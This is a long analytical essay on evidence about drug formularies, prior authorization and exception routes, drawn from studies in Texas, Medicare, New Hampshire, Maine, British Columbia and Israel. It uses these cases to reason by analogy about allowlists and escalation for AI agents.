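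Stockholm achieved high adherence to its drug list through advice alone. The "Wise List" recommends drugs for common conditions, but doctors can ignore it, just as an agent can ignore a limit written in its prompt. *High adherence to the 'Wise List' treatment recommendations in Stockholm* (2017) tracked the list over 15 years, when it had between 175 and 212 core drugs. The share of prescribing that followed the core recommendations rose from 75% in 2000 to 84% in 2015. In primary care, it rose from 80% to 90% between 2005 and 2015, and the spread between practices narrowed from 32% to 13%.

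A short list can therefore cover most of what doctors prescribe. But the paper gives other possible reasons for Stockholm's high adherence: continuing education, feedback to prescribers, financial incentives, and respected experts who chose the drugs under strict rules on conflicts of interest. Adherence could also have risen because the committee moved the list closer to what doctors already wanted to prescribe. The paper did not measure whether patients did any better, so it is evidence that doctors will accept a short list, but not that the list prevents harm.

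### Texas and opioids

The best evidence that a restriction itself changes prescribing comes from Texas. In 2011 the state introduced a closed formulary for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for the treatment of injuries at work. Doctors needed the insurer's approval before prescribing any of about 150 drugs with "N" status ("not recommended"). According to LexisNexis' *Study of Texas Closed Formulary Offers Hope* (2016), a drug generally got this label either because patients were likely to abuse it or become addicted to it, or because it was expensive and had cheaper alternatives.

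Texas applied the rule to new injuries first and to older ones only in 2013. For a while, two workers with similar injuries could be under different rules because one had been hurt a few weeks earlier. *The Impact of a Closed Formulary on Prescribing Patterns* (Dillender, 2016) compares bills from the same months of 2013 for workers injured just before and just after the cutoff date. News about opioids, new drugs and changes in medical fashion would have affected both groups, so they can't explain a difference between them.

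Workers under the formulary were half as likely to receive a restricted drug, and spending on those drugs was 40 to 52% lower. Dillender found no increase in prescriptions for unrestricted drugs or in spending on other medical care. A longer paper, *What happens when the insurer can say no?* (Dillender, 2018), did find some switching to unrestricted drugs, but no large increase in spending on them. It also found a drastic fall in the drug combinations that had contributed most to the rise in overdoses. That fall is probably the strongest evidence here that a restriction reduced exposure to a known danger.

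But Dillender found little evidence that the rule affected the riskiest uses more than others. If reviewers had been carefully separating dangerous requests from reasonable ones, the riskiest prescriptions would probably have fallen the most. The result fits better with a rule that works by making every restricted prescription a nuisance, though it doesn't prove that.

Texas officials' figures are more dramatic but easier to misread. The early figures come from an analysis reported by Claims Journal (2016), and the later ones from the Texas Department of Insurance's *Snapshot* (2023).

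| Change in opioid prescriptions | Restricted opioids | Other opioids |
|---|---|---|
| Early analysis, before and after the formulary | down 81% | down 8% |
| 2009 to 2022 | 48,000 to 2,000 (down 96%) | 507,000 to 76,000 (down 85%) |

In the early figures, prescriptions for drugs that needed approval fell steeply and prescriptions for other drugs barely changed, as one would expect if the formulary was responsible. Over the longer period, both fell a great deal. Opioid prescriptions dropped by 477,000, and about nine-tenths of that drop was in opioids that never needed approval. The formulary can't have blocked those prescriptions, although it may have made doctors warier of opioids in general. The number of workers' compensation claims with any prescription also fell by 57%. LexisNexis cites research that found a decline in long-term opioid use among injured workers in 25 states, most of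 which had no closed formulary.

None of this shows whether the workers were healthier. Dillender's bills recorded prescriptions and costs, but not whether a worker was in more pain or got the drug some other way. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Snapshot* (2019) reports that the share of injured employees who returned to work rose from 90% to 94% in one group and from 87% to 90% in another, while scores for mental functioning hardly changed. But the department says it did not try to measure cause and effect, and the American job market was recovering from a recession in those years. Still, there is no sign of disaster among patients who went without the restricted drugs.

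The Texas "closed formulary" is also limited as evidence about allowlists, because it works as a denylist for FDA-approved drugs. Doctors can prescribe any approved drug that isn't on the "N" list. The formulary acts as an allowlist only in restricting experimental drugs and drugs that a pharmacy mixes itself. The Texas results show that requiring approval for drugs known to be dangerous reduces their use, but they aren't evidence about dangers that nobody has identified.

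### Hazards nobody knows about yet

Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The imaginary committee did not know about this risk in 1999. It limited the drug to patients prone to stomach bleeding because ibuprofen was cheaper and about as good for everyone else. The limit would still have protected most of the hospital's patients from the risk.

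The main advantage of an allowlist over a denylist is that it can also stop dangers that no one has identified yet. Under the Texas rule, a newly approved painkiller would have been available at once.

How well a hospital protects patients from a harmful new drug depends on how long it withholds or restricts the drug. Rofecoxib was on sale for more than five years. If a hospital had taken 180 days to decide, the time Part D committees normally have, and then listed it without conditions, the delay would have covered less than a tenth of that period. A lasting condition, such as "only for patients at risk of stomach bleeding", would have prevented far more exposure. Salzburg does something similar with antibiotics by automatically putting new ones on the restricted list, though mainly to slow resistance.

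Waiting helps only if somebody discovers the danger in the meantime. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with an older painkiller, so a committee that waited two years to list the drug would have had a warning. A cautious hospital benefits from trials and from the experience of patients at less cautious hospitals. A company that keeps a new tool off its agent's list for six months will learn nothing about the tool if nobody tests it or uses it elsewhere during that time.

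The same delay also withholds good drugs. Suppose ten new drugs come out, and each would prevent serious illness in 20 more of a health system's patients a year than the drugs already on the list. One of the ten also has a hidden hazard that would seriously harm 150 patients a year, and researchers will take a year to discover it. Holding back all ten for that year prevents 150 injuries but denies 200 patients the benefit, so the delay does more harm than good. If the listed drugs were nearly as good, and each new drug would help only five more patients a year, the delay would deny 50 patients the benefit and still prevent 150 injuries.

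The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the case for waiting depends on what is already on the list. Rofecoxib was a good drug to wait on because most patients could take ibuprofen instead, whereas the first effective drug for a fatal disease would be a bad one to delay. Similarly, approving an agent's second tool for searching the same mailbox can wait, but approving the only tool that can stop a runaway payment probably shouldn't.

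In practice, formularies often restrict little. *Association Between FDA Black Box Warnings and Medicare Formulary Coverage Changes* (Dhruva, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2017) compared coverage of drugs before and after the FDA added a boxed warning, its strongest warning short of taking a drug off the market. One was rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that received a boxed warning about heart failure in August 2007. Just before the warning, 78% of Medicare formularies covered it without prior authorization or step therapy, so those formularies gave patients no protection against a hazard that had not yet been announced.

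### Lists vetted for price

When an insurer leaves a drug off its list, we can often infer very little about the drug's safety. American insurers commonly hire pharmacy benefit managers, companies that negotiate drug prices and run formularies, and these managers exclude some drugs in return for better prices on competing drugs.

Sydor, Bergin and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Effects of Formulary Exclusions*, examined the formulary of Express Scripts, one of the largest pharmacy benefit managers. Replacing a brand-name drug with a generic raises little safety concern, because the patient gets the same active ingredient. But 55% of the substitutions that Express Scripts required did not give the patient a generic or near-identical copy of the same drug in the same form. In some cases, the formulary excluded a drug and offered no alternative.

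So 55% of the substitutions needed a medical judgment, which a price comparison can't supply. They weren't necessarily dangerous, since the FDA has approved the replacement drugs too, and hospital committees also swap one ingredient for another when they judge that the effect will be similar. Sydor and colleagues estimate large numbers of injuries from such exclusions, but those estimates come from a model, not from observed patients.

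Even when an insurer chooses drugs by price, a committee may first have rejected those it considers unsafe or useless. The resulting list is weak evidence that the drugs on it are acceptable and almost no evidence that the others are dangerous. An agent's allowlist would have the same weakness if the company chose tools because they were cheap to run and then treated the list as a safety measure.

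Insurers' response to new warnings is a fair test of how much safety matters in these lists. Dhruva and colleagues studied ten boxed warnings about death or heart risks, on nine drugs that all had safer alternatives. CMS lets insurers add restrictions at any time after such a warning. Two years after each warning, formularies had become more restrictive on average in five of the ten cases, but for seven of the nine drugs, most formularies still had no restriction.

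A boxed warning may concern only a small group of patients, so it is not always a good reason to restrict a drug. But some of the formularies' responses to these warnings are hard to justify that way. In 2010 the FDA warned that propylthiouracil, a thyroid drug, could cause fatal liver failure and was only for patients who could not tolerate the alternative, methimazole. Every Medicare formulary had covered propylthiouracil without restriction before the warning, and two years later coverage had not changed significantly.

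## What happens to cases outside the list

When a formulary blocks a prescription, the patient switches to another drug, goes without, or gets an exception. Cases outside an AI agent's allowlist can end in the same three ways. For example, a shop's agent that can't refund $80 for a cracked kettle can offer store credit, tell the customer it can't help, or pass the case to a manager.

The harm depends on how many cases end in each of these outcomes. Suppose a rule stops 100 patients from getting a drug. Each patient who takes the listed alternative is ill for one extra day, and each who takes nothing is ill for ten. The rule adds 190 days of illness if 90 patients switch and 10 go without, but 910 if 10 switch and 90 go without. Use of the restricted drug falls by the same amount either way, so a hospital that tracked only the drug's use couldn't tell which had happened.

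### A lottery among Medicare plans

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of this split. Comparing patients whose insurers do and don't require prior authorization normally reveals little, because people who need a drug tend to avoid plans that restrict it. The study avoids this problem by using random assignment in Medicare Part D. Medicare pays the premiums of people on low incomes, up to a limit. If a plan's premium rises above the limit, or the plan closes, Medicare moves its low-income members to a randomly chosen plan under the limit, unless they choose one themselves. About 91% end up in the plan Medicare picked.

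These plans can have very different rules. Of the nine available to this group in New York in 2009, four covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor without restriction, two required prior authorization, and three didn't cover it. Two people with the same condition could therefore face different rules by chance. Both would pay almost nothing for any covered drug, so price couldn't explain a difference in use. Using data from 2007 to 2015, Brot and colleagues compared the use of each drug between people whose plans restricted it and people in the same region and year whose plans did not.

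Prior authorization reduced the share of people who used a drug by 26.9%. Of every 100 people who would have taken the drug without the rule, roughly 73 still got it, 13 or 14 switched to another drug of the same class, and 13 or 14 took no drug of that class.

Most of the people who lost the drug probably lost it without anyone requesting it for them. Brot and colleagues had no data on requests, so they took a rejection rate of 4% from earlier studies. At that rate, if 73 people got the drug, about 76 requests were made and 3 were refused. The other 24 people who lost the drug would have had no request made for them. Even at 15%, the highest rate they considered, the same would be true of about half of the people who lost the drug.

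An insurer that approves 96% of requests can still be keeping a drug from a quarter of the people who would otherwise take it. Similarly, a company would be wrong to conclude that an agent's allowlist did almost no harm just because managers approved nearly all of the agent's escalations. It would also need to count the tasks that the agent or the user dropped.

Some patients go without a drug that their insurer would probably have approved. Brot and colleagues suspect that many of them find out about the rule at the pharmacy counter and never go back to the doctor, the only person who can fill in the request form. They cite an industry survey in which 83% of requests began after a patient had run into the restriction, and only 17% when the doctor wrote the prescription. The rule mostly discouraged people from starting a drug, and had less effect on those who had taken it the year before.

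### Who goes without

A restriction does less damage if it deters the people who need the drug least. There is some evidence of this in the Medicare data, where the effect was smaller for drug classes with large benefits, such as heart drugs and antidepressants. The effect was also smaller for drugs that insurers typically restrict for safety, so the 26.9% figure may overstate how much a safety list deters use.

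Other results are less encouraging. The rule had a larger effect on older patients and on non-white patients, and it is hard to see why either group would need its prescriptions less. Brot and colleagues also checked the drugs against recommendations from NICE, the British body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost. Use fell slightly more for drugs NICE recommends than for those it advises against, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

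Among people with five or more chronic conditions, another drug in the class replaced 79% of the lost use, compared with 38% among people with none. Perhaps sicker people see their doctors more often, so somebody notices the missing drug at the next visit.

Brot and colleagues then simulated what would happen if Medicare banned prior authorization. Spending on drugs would rise by $96 per person a year, or 3.6%, and paperwork costs would fall by about $10. On these figures, the paperwork that doctors often complain about is a minor cost compared with the drugs that patients stop getting. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the value of those drugs to the patients who lose them.

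To estimate this value, Brot and colleagues looked at how a similar group of people responded when their drugs became almost free. If prior authorization deters only the people who value a drug least, the lost drugs were worth about $56 per person a year. If it deters people at random, they were worth about $207. The net saving of $86 falls between the two, so the rule is worthwhile only if it deters mostly people who place a low value on the drugs. An earlier version of *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* concluded that the savings probably exceeded what patients would have paid. The 2024 version calls the question unclear, which seems right given how far apart the two estimates are.

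In a second simulation, Brot and colleagues extended prior authorization to every drug that plans covered without restriction. The extra paperwork would cost more than the extra restrictions saved, and 91% of the people deterred by the new requirement would take no drug at all, presumably because the alternatives would need approval too. This is a long extrapolation, since insurers have never restricted many of these drugs. But the simulated rule resembles an AI agent's allowlist more than Part D does, because everything missing from an allowlist needs approval.

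The study provides little evidence about health. Brot and colleagues estimated that being assigned a plan that restricted all of a person's existing drugs, rather than none, lowered deaths within the year by 3.1%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20.1% fall to a 13.8% rise. Drugs for cholesterol or blood pressure may also take years to affect whether someone dies, so even a study this large could miss real harm.

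The rules have changed somewhat since 2015, when doctors mostly faxed the forms. According to AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organization, insurers pledged in June 2025 to streamline prior authorization, and by April 2026 had reported 6.5 million fewer authorizations. The split may have changed, but nobody seems to have measured it again with a design this good.

### Three prescriptions a month

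Clearer evidence on health comes from harsher rules and more vulnerable patients. In the early 1980s, New Hampshire's Medicaid program, the public insurance for people on low incomes, stopped paying for more than three prescriptions per patient a month. This was a cap rather than a list, but it similarly left any further prescriptions outside what the program covered. The cap lasted 11 months, until a lawsuit led the state to replace it with a charge of $1 per prescription.

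Soumerai (2003), in *Unintended Outcomes of Medicaid Drug Cost-Containment Policies on the Chronically Mentally Ill*, reviews a series of studies that compared New Hampshire with New Jersey, which had no cap. Prescriptions for drugs of limited efficacy fell by 58%, for drugs that mainly relieve symptoms by 38%, and for drugs with important effects on illness or death by 28%. So patients and doctors did try to give up the least useful drugs first, but they also gave up essential ones. Prescribing returned to nearly its old level once the cap ended, so doctors probably had not decided these drugs were unnecessary.

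A 1991 study followed people aged 60 or over who took at least three essential drugs, including one for a chronic illness such as heart disease or diabetes. Their use of essential drugs fell by 35%. Hospital admissions did not rise significantly, but these patients were about twice as likely as similar patients in New Jersey to enter a nursing home. The extra nursing home care cost more than the state saved on drugs. Soumerai suggests that some patients became sicker without their drugs and that others ran short of money because they bought the drugs themselves. The cap also did not apply in nursing homes, so patients who moved into one regained full coverage.

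Soumerai, McLaughlin and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of a limit on Medicaid drug-reimbursement benefits*, studied 268 people with schizophrenia in New Hampshire and 1,959 in New Jersey. Under the reimbursement cap, Medicaid paid for about 15% fewer antipsychotic prescriptions and 49% fewer prescriptions for antidepressants and lithium. Visits to community mental health centers rose by 43 to 57% and use of emergency mental health care rose sharply, but admissions to psychiatric hospitals did not change. The additional care cost $1,530 per patient, 17 times what Medicaid saved on their drugs. The ratio is high partly because the antipsychotics of the time were cheap generics, and a cap on expensive drugs would save more.

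One woman with schizophrenia and diabetes had been taking an antipsychotic, a drug for movement problems, a heart drug and insulin. When a cap on the number of drugs forced her to drop one, she dropped the insulin and was hospitalized with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition caused by a lack of insulin. None of her other three drugs could replace insulin, and the cap applied regardless of which drug she gave up.

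The mental health centers responded by handing out antipsychotics themselves, in effect creating their own exception route, paid for from the state's mental health budget. Antipsychotic use therefore probably fell less than Medicaid's records indicate, and patients might have fared worse without the centers.

### Maine's preferred antipsychotics

In July 2003 Maine's Medicaid program began requiring prior authorization for certain antipsychotics, including olanzapine and aripiprazole. A doctor had to try a preferred drug first, starting with risperidone, or submit a form with supporting notes showing that the patient needed a different one. So Maine, unlike New Hampshire, offered both a listed alternative and a formal exception. The rule applied only to new prescriptions, and Maine withdrew it for antipsychotics after eight months.

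A 2008 study by Soumerai and colleagues compared patients with schizophrenia in Maine and New Hampshire. Harvard Medical School reported that patients under Maine's rule were 29% more likely to stop or interrupt their medication, and that the state saved little or nothing. The margin of error for the 29% figure was wide, from 2% to 63%. Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, helped fund the study and employed two of its nine authors. The company had an obvious interest in the result, though that doesn't make it wrong.

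The same research group studied bipolar disorder in *Effects of Prior Authorization on Medication Discontinuation Among Medicaid Beneficiaries*. Among people newly starting treatment in Maine, the rate of stopping all bipolar medication after the first month was 2.28 times what New Hampshire's trend would have predicted. The rate of switching did not change. Maine saved about $27 per patient over eight months, and the paper suggests that most of this may have come from people stopping treatment rather than taking a cheaper drug.

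The figure of 2.28 is less reliable than it looks, partly because the New Hampshire comparison group had only 133 people in each period. By 250 days after starting treatment, the share of patients who had stopped was 10 percentage points higher than a year earlier in Maine and 6 points lower in New Hampshire, so over a third of the 16-point gap came from the improvement in New Hampshire. The study also did not measure relapses or hospital stays. Still, a 10-point rise in Maine is large for an illness in which stopping treatment raises the risk of suicide.

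The rule had no visible effect on stopping in the first 30 days, possibly because patients began on a preferred drug and gave up only later, when it caused side effects or didn't help and the next drug required paperwork. If so, a pharmacy would have recorded a successful substitution for a patient who stopped treatment a month or two later. A company that counts a task as done once its agent has used a permitted tool could have a similar problem. For example, the kettle customer might accept store credit today and dispute the charge with her bank next month.

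### Switching blood pressure drugs in British Columbia

Some restrictions avoid this kind of damage. In January 1997 British Columbia introduced reference pricing for ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure, for residents aged 65 or over. The province paid up to $27 a month, and patients who wanted a more expensive drug in the class paid the difference. Doctors could request an exemption, and the province automatically exempted patients with diabetes or asthma.

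Policies like this one cause non-medical switching, which means changing a patient's drug for reasons other than health, usually cost. Many of these patients are doing well on their current drug, so switching exposes them to risk with no medical benefit.

*Outcomes of Reference Pricing for Angiotensin-Converting–Enzyme Inhibitors* (Schneeweiss, Walker and colleagues, 2002) followed 37,362 people who had been taking the more expensive drugs. About three-quarters stayed on them, and 5,353 switched to a fully covered drug in the first six months. The policy was not associated with any change in doctor visits, hospital stays, admissions to long-term care or deaths. Patients were less likely to stop treatment for high blood pressure than before the policy.

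For two months, people who switched drugs made 11% more visits to doctors than people who didn't. They also had 19% more emergency hospital admissions, though this difference could be chance. Both differences then disappeared. Some of the extra visits may just have been to check how patients were doing on the new drug.

Schneeweiss, Dormuth and colleagues estimated that the policy also saved a net $5.8 million in its first year, after $0.42 million in administrative costs and despite generous exemptions. About a sixth of the gross savings came from shifting costs to patients.

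*The Fantasy of Reference Pricing*, from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favors free markets, disagrees. It argues that patients on the more expensive ACE inhibitors were more likely to need hospital surgery in the short run. It also reports that reference pricing for nitrates, another class of heart drugs, multiplied the odds of admission for heart bypass surgery or angioplasty by six or seven. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a change in which nitrate the province pays for, and one would want to rule out that the affected patients already had more severe heart disease. But the study by Schneeweiss and colleagues covers only ACE inhibitors, so it can't show what happened to patients on nitrates.

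### Why the results differ

| Rule | Permitted alternative | Way to keep the original drug | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare prior authorization | Often another drug of the class | Insurer's approval | Half of those deterred took nothing; effect on health unknown |
| New Hampshire's cap | None for a needed fourth drug | Pay the full price | More nursing home and emergency care |
| Maine's prior authorization | Other antipsychotics, which might not suit the patient | Form, or failure on a preferred drug | More interrupted treatment |
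| British Columbia's reference pricing | Very similar drugs | Exemption, or pay the difference | Little lasting harm measured |

The availability of a good substitute probably explains most of the difference. Most patients can switch from one ACE inhibitor to another, but people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder respond very differently to different drugs, and some find one that works only after several failures. The bipolar study makes the same argument, citing earlier research in which prior authorization saved money without worse outcomes in classes where the drugs were highly interchangeable and the expensive ones were not necessarily better.

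Patients also differed in how well they could withstand a gap in treatment. Missing blood pressure pills for two weeks rarely causes a crisis, while a gap in antipsychotic treatment can bring on a psychotic episode. Illness can also make it harder to get an exception, because someone who is becoming psychotic is less able to follow up with a doctor about a form. This may be why the sickest Medicare patients, who had many illnesses but mostly found substitutes, seem to have coped better than psychiatric patients in Maine, whose illness could interfere with asking for help.

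An exception route helps only if people use it. Maine had one, and treatment was still interrupted more often. In British Columbia, patients could keep their original drug without anyone's permission by paying a little more at the pharmacy. Even a small burden on doctors can have a large effect. Soumerai describes a 1989 New York rule that sent the state a copy of every prescription for benzodiazepines, which are sedatives that also treat seizures. Doctors did not need the state's approval, but prescribing fell by more than half within a year. It fell about as sharply among patients with seizure disorders, who had a clear medical need.

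Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. British Columbia had better substitutes, less fragile patients and easier exemptions than Maine, and any of these could have made the difference. The studies also measured different things. Brot and colleagues might have found harm if they had been able to study only patients with schizophrenia, and a study of healthier patients in New Hampshire might have found none.

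### What the reviews add

In *A systematic literature review assessing the directional impact of managed care formulary restrictions* (2014), Happe and colleagues collected 93 American studies with 262 outcomes. Restrictions were associated with worse results in 49.6% of all outcomes and in 68.3% of those that measured whether patients kept taking their medication. But only 11 of the 262 outcomes measured patients' health directly, and about 60% of the studies concerned charges to patients rather than lists or approvals.

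Park, Raza and colleagues (2017) focused on prior authorization and step therapy in *The Effect of Formulary Restrictions on Patient and Payer Outcomes*. They found 59 studies with 164 outcomes, of which 50.6% were negative and 40.2% positive. Of the 12 clinical outcomes, 11 were negative, compared with 4 of 11 in the earlier review. At first glance, this looks like much stronger evidence of harm to patients.

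Much of the difference may come from how the two teams counted. Happe and colleagues classed results that were not statistically significant as neutral, while Park and colleagues classed them as positive or negative according to their direction. Of the 83 outcomes that Park and colleagues counted as negative, 47 were statistically significant, as were 33 of the 66 they counted as positive. If only significant results are counted as positive or negative, 29% of the outcomes were negative, 20% were positive, and 51% showed no clear effect.

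The totals also give every outcome the same weight, whatever it measures and however large the study. A fall in an insurer's drug spending counts as one positive outcome, and a rise in hospital stays counts as one negative outcome. More doctor visits count as negative, though Park and colleagues acknowledge that they may be a good sign for a chronic disease. Only one of the 59 studies was a randomized trial, and 13 were available only as conference abstracts.

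Novartis, a drug company, funded the 2017 review, and all five authors worked for it or a subsidiary. Drug companies lose sales when insurers restrict their products, so they have a reason to publicize the harms. Such ties are common in this field. Eli Lilly supported the symposium at which Soumerai presented the New Hampshire review, and staff of Otsuka, which sells antipsychotics, co-wrote *Open Access to Antipsychotics in State Medicaid Programs* (Patel, Baser and colleagues, 2025), a recent comparison of state rules on those drugs. Insurers have the opposite interest. The New Hampshire findings are harder to dismiss on these grounds because the drugs were mostly old and cheap.

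The most recent review, *Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness* (2025; in print January 2026), covers 25 studies and reports associations between prior authorization and worsening disease, preventable hospital stays and, in cancer, shorter relapse-free survival. Some of this harm comes from waiting for approval rather than from never getting it. But the reviewers set out to gather evidence of harm, so a study that found none, or found a benefit, had little chance of affecting their conclusion. Their search can show that harm happens but not how often, and they acknowledge that a small number of retrospective studies cannot adequately quantify it.

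Together, the reviews make it fairly certain that restrictions lead some patients to stop taking medication, but they are much weaker evidence on how many of those patients become sicker as a result. The New Hampshire studies are better evidence of serious harm than any of the percentages in the reviews, because they tracked the same patients before, during and after the cap, and most of the effects faded once it ended.

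### More use of what is permitted

Substitution can also cause harm that would not show up in any individual patient's record. Displacement occurs when a restriction moves many people to the same permitted drug, which raises total use of that drug and any risks that depend on total use. *A Critical Analysis of Studies of State Drug Reimbursement Policies* warns that the replacement for a restricted drug may be less effective, more toxic or even more expensive.

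Antibiotics are the clearest case. The 69% rise in imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* mentioned earlier comes from a study of a New York hospital by Rahal, Urban and colleagues (1998). To control *Klebsiella* that resisted cephalosporins, a large and widely used class of antibiotics, the hospital restricted almost all use of the class. Infections with the resistant *Klebsiella* fell significantly.

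But doctors still had infections to treat. *Controlling Antibiotic Resistance* (1998) reports that they turned to imipenem and that resistance to it grew. An editorial published with the study compared this to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else.

Rahal and colleagues still judged the restriction a success. All but one of the imipenem-resistant samples responded to other antibiotics, so doctors could still treat the infections, and bacteria resistant to several drugs became less common overall. That verdict seems reasonable for the first year. These results would be less reassuring if the hospital had later restricted imipenem too, because doctors would have switched to one of the antibiotics that still worked against the resistant *Pseudomonas*.

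Each prescription of imipenem may have been sensible, since the danger came from total use. When a committee approves a drug, it implicitly assumes some level of use, and restricting an alternative drug can make that assumption wrong even if the approved drug's entry hasn't changed.

Restricting one of an AI agent's actions can make another riskier. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue store credit of any amount, because customers ask for it about once a week and staff review every case. The shop then limits the agent's refunds to $50, and the agent starts offering credit for every larger complaint, perhaps 40 times a day. Staff can no longer review each case, and customers who invent complaints soon learn that credit is easy to get. Store credit has become riskier even though the rule for it hasn't changed. To notice this, the shop would have to track how often the agent uses each permitted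 action, including the ones the shop considers safe.

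## Exception routes: who decides, on what information, and how well

A reviewer who decides outside cases can wrongly approve a bad request or wrongly refuse a good one. If the online shop's agent passes the $80 kettle refund to a manager and the manager turns it down, that is a wrongful refusal, because the shop owes the customer the money. Paying the same $80 to someone who invented the crack would be a wrongful approval. A manager can eliminate wrongful refusals by approving every request, or wrongful approvals by refusing every request, so the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

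### A hospital pharmacist

At UC San Diego Health, according to Martino and colleagues, a pharmacist who receives an order for an unlisted drug first looks for a listed alternative. If there is one, the pharmacist substitutes it when the P&T committee has authorized the swap in advance, and asks the doctor for a new order when it hasn't. If there is no alternative and the drug suits the patient, the pharmacist fills the order as written, though a drug costing more than $5,000 also needs a manager's approval. Drugs restricted to outpatients have a separate route, in which an authorized pharmacist, a pharmacy manager or the committee's chair can approve use on a ward.

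A reviewer like this can question the doctor and suggest an alternative, so many cases probably end without a refusal. But doctors can also pressure the reviewer, and patients can pressure the doctors. In *Investigating physicians' views on non-formulary prescribing*, Nazar, Al Hail and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 senior doctors at Qatar's main hospital provider who had requested an unlisted drug in the past year. All of them said they tried to prescribe from the list. Some described patients for whom one listed drug after another had failed, and others described patients who insisted on continuing a drug they had started abroad. One doctor felt obliged to give in about 10% of the time.

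Nazar and colleagues also cite studies in which up to 70% of the use of unlisted drugs was inappropriate or broke the hospital's policy. That figure includes failures to follow the procedure as well as poor choices of drug, but it still suggests that wrongful approvals are common in at least some hospitals.

### A Medicare drug plan

Medicare's route is more formal, and the reviewer works from documents. If a Part D plan doesn't list a patient's drug, the patient or their doctor can ask the insurer for an exception, but the doctor has to supply the statement of medical need. CMS lets the doctor give it by phone, although the insurer may then ask for it in writing.

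The law sets a deadline for each decision. The table uses the 2026 figures in CMS's *Medicare Prescription Drug (Part D) Coverage Determination/Appeals Process*.

| Stage | Who decides | Standard deadline | Urgent deadline | Minimum amount in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Insurer | 72 hours | 24 hours | – |
| First appeal | Same insurer | 7 days | 72 hours | – |
| Second appeal | Independent contractor | 7 days | 72 hours | – |
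| Third appeal | Administrative law judge | 90 days | 10 days | $200 |
| Fourth appeal | Medicare Appeals Council | 90 days | 10 days | – |
| Lawsuit | Federal district court | – | – | $1,960 |

The 72 hours for deciding an exception request begin only when the doctor's statement arrives, so if the doctor takes two weeks to send it, the decision can come two weeks later. According to CMS's *Reconsideration by the Part D Independent Review Entity*, the contractor that hears second appeals can also take up to 14 extra days if the statement is still missing.

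The insurer makes the first two decisions. It bears part of the drug's cost and sets many of its own criteria. *Characteristics of Prior Authorization Policies for New Drugs in Medicare Part D* found that, for 43 of 109 new drugs, at least one large insurer had stricter requirements than the FDA-approved label. Two reviewers could therefore both follow their rules correctly and still decide the same case differently.

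### Maccabi's exemptions committee

Maccabi Healthcare Services is the second largest of Israel's four public health funds, with about 2.7 million members. The government budgets for the drugs on a national list, and a patient who wants the fund to pay for something else can apply to its exemptions committee. The committee has 12 members with one vote each: six doctors, three pharmacists, a social worker, a legal adviser and a budget adviser. They consider the evidence for the drug, the alternatives, the urgency and how unusual the case is. They also estimate what it would cost to treat every patient with the same medical profile for a year, so they are partly deciding whether to set a precedent.

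*Factors affecting decisions of an HMO Drug Exemptions Committee* (Topol, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) covers 335 requests from adults between June 2017 and December 2018. It excludes requests for cancer and blood diseases, which made up 60% of all requests. The committee approved 282 (84%) and refused 53, nearly always unanimously.

Cost mattered most to the committee, which refused 45 of the 76 requests above the fund's cost limit (59%) but only 8 of the 259 below it (3%). After adjustment for other factors, approval was also more likely for rare diseases and for drugs with at least moderate evidence behind them, and less likely if an alternative existed. Evidence of that quality multiplied the odds of approval by about 41, but only 20 requests had weak evidence, so the plausible range is 7 to 237.

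Topol and colleagues then followed the patients for a median of 33 months and judged from their medical records whether each decision turned out well. An approval counted as a success if the patient clearly benefited. A refusal counted as a success if the patient did well without the drug, or got it through private insurance and did not benefit. By this standard, 76% of approvals and 47% of refusals were successes. The paper's abstract gives 75% for all decisions, but its counts (240 of 335) come to 72%.

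So more than half of the refused patients either got worse or got the drug some other way and benefited from it. The committee may have expected a drug to help but refused it because of the cost, so these outcomes don't show that it misjudged the medicine in every case. It's also impossible to tell whether the patients who got worse would have done better on the drug.

The committee's overall score might also have been as high if it had approved all 335 requests. If the 28 patients whose refusals turned out badly had all benefited from the drug, at least 243 decisions would have counted as successes, compared with the 240 the committee achieved. When most requests are good, a reviewer who approves everything can look about as accurate as a careful one. None of the committee's medical criteria predicted which decisions would turn out well. Only cost did, with 75% of decisions below the limit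 succeeding and 59% of those above it.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of accuracy

Few insurers follow patients who use their exception routes for years, as Maccabi did, so people often judge insurers by how many refusals they reverse on appeal. These are official figures for Medicare, including Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide medical as well as drug coverage.

| Requests | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals at least partly successful |
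|---|---|---|---|
| Part D drugs, 2017 | 35% | 26% | 73% |
| Medicare Advantage services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Nursing facility admissions under Medicare Advantage, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage services, 2025, standard requests to the largest insurers | 12% | not reported | 67% |

The drug figures come from *Some Medicare Part D Beneficiaries Face Avoidable Extra Steps* (2019), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The nursing figures cover 19 insurers and come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026). KFF, a health policy research organization, compiled the other figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*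 (both 2026).

The 35% refusal rate for drugs is far above the 4% that Brot and colleagues assumed when they estimated how many requests are never made, and well above their upper figure of 15%. The rates aren't quite comparable, because the 35% also includes requests for unlisted drugs and lower copayments, and one patient can make several requests. But if insurers refuse prior authorization anywhere near that often, refusals account for more of the lost drugs than Brot and colleagues thought, and unmade requests account for fewer.

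Appeals succeeded 80.7% of the time in 2024, but too few refusals were appealed for that rate to show how often insurers were wrong. For every 1,000 refusals, patients and doctors appealed 115, of which insurers reversed 93 and upheld 22. Between 9% and 98% of all refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the 885 that nobody appealed were correct.

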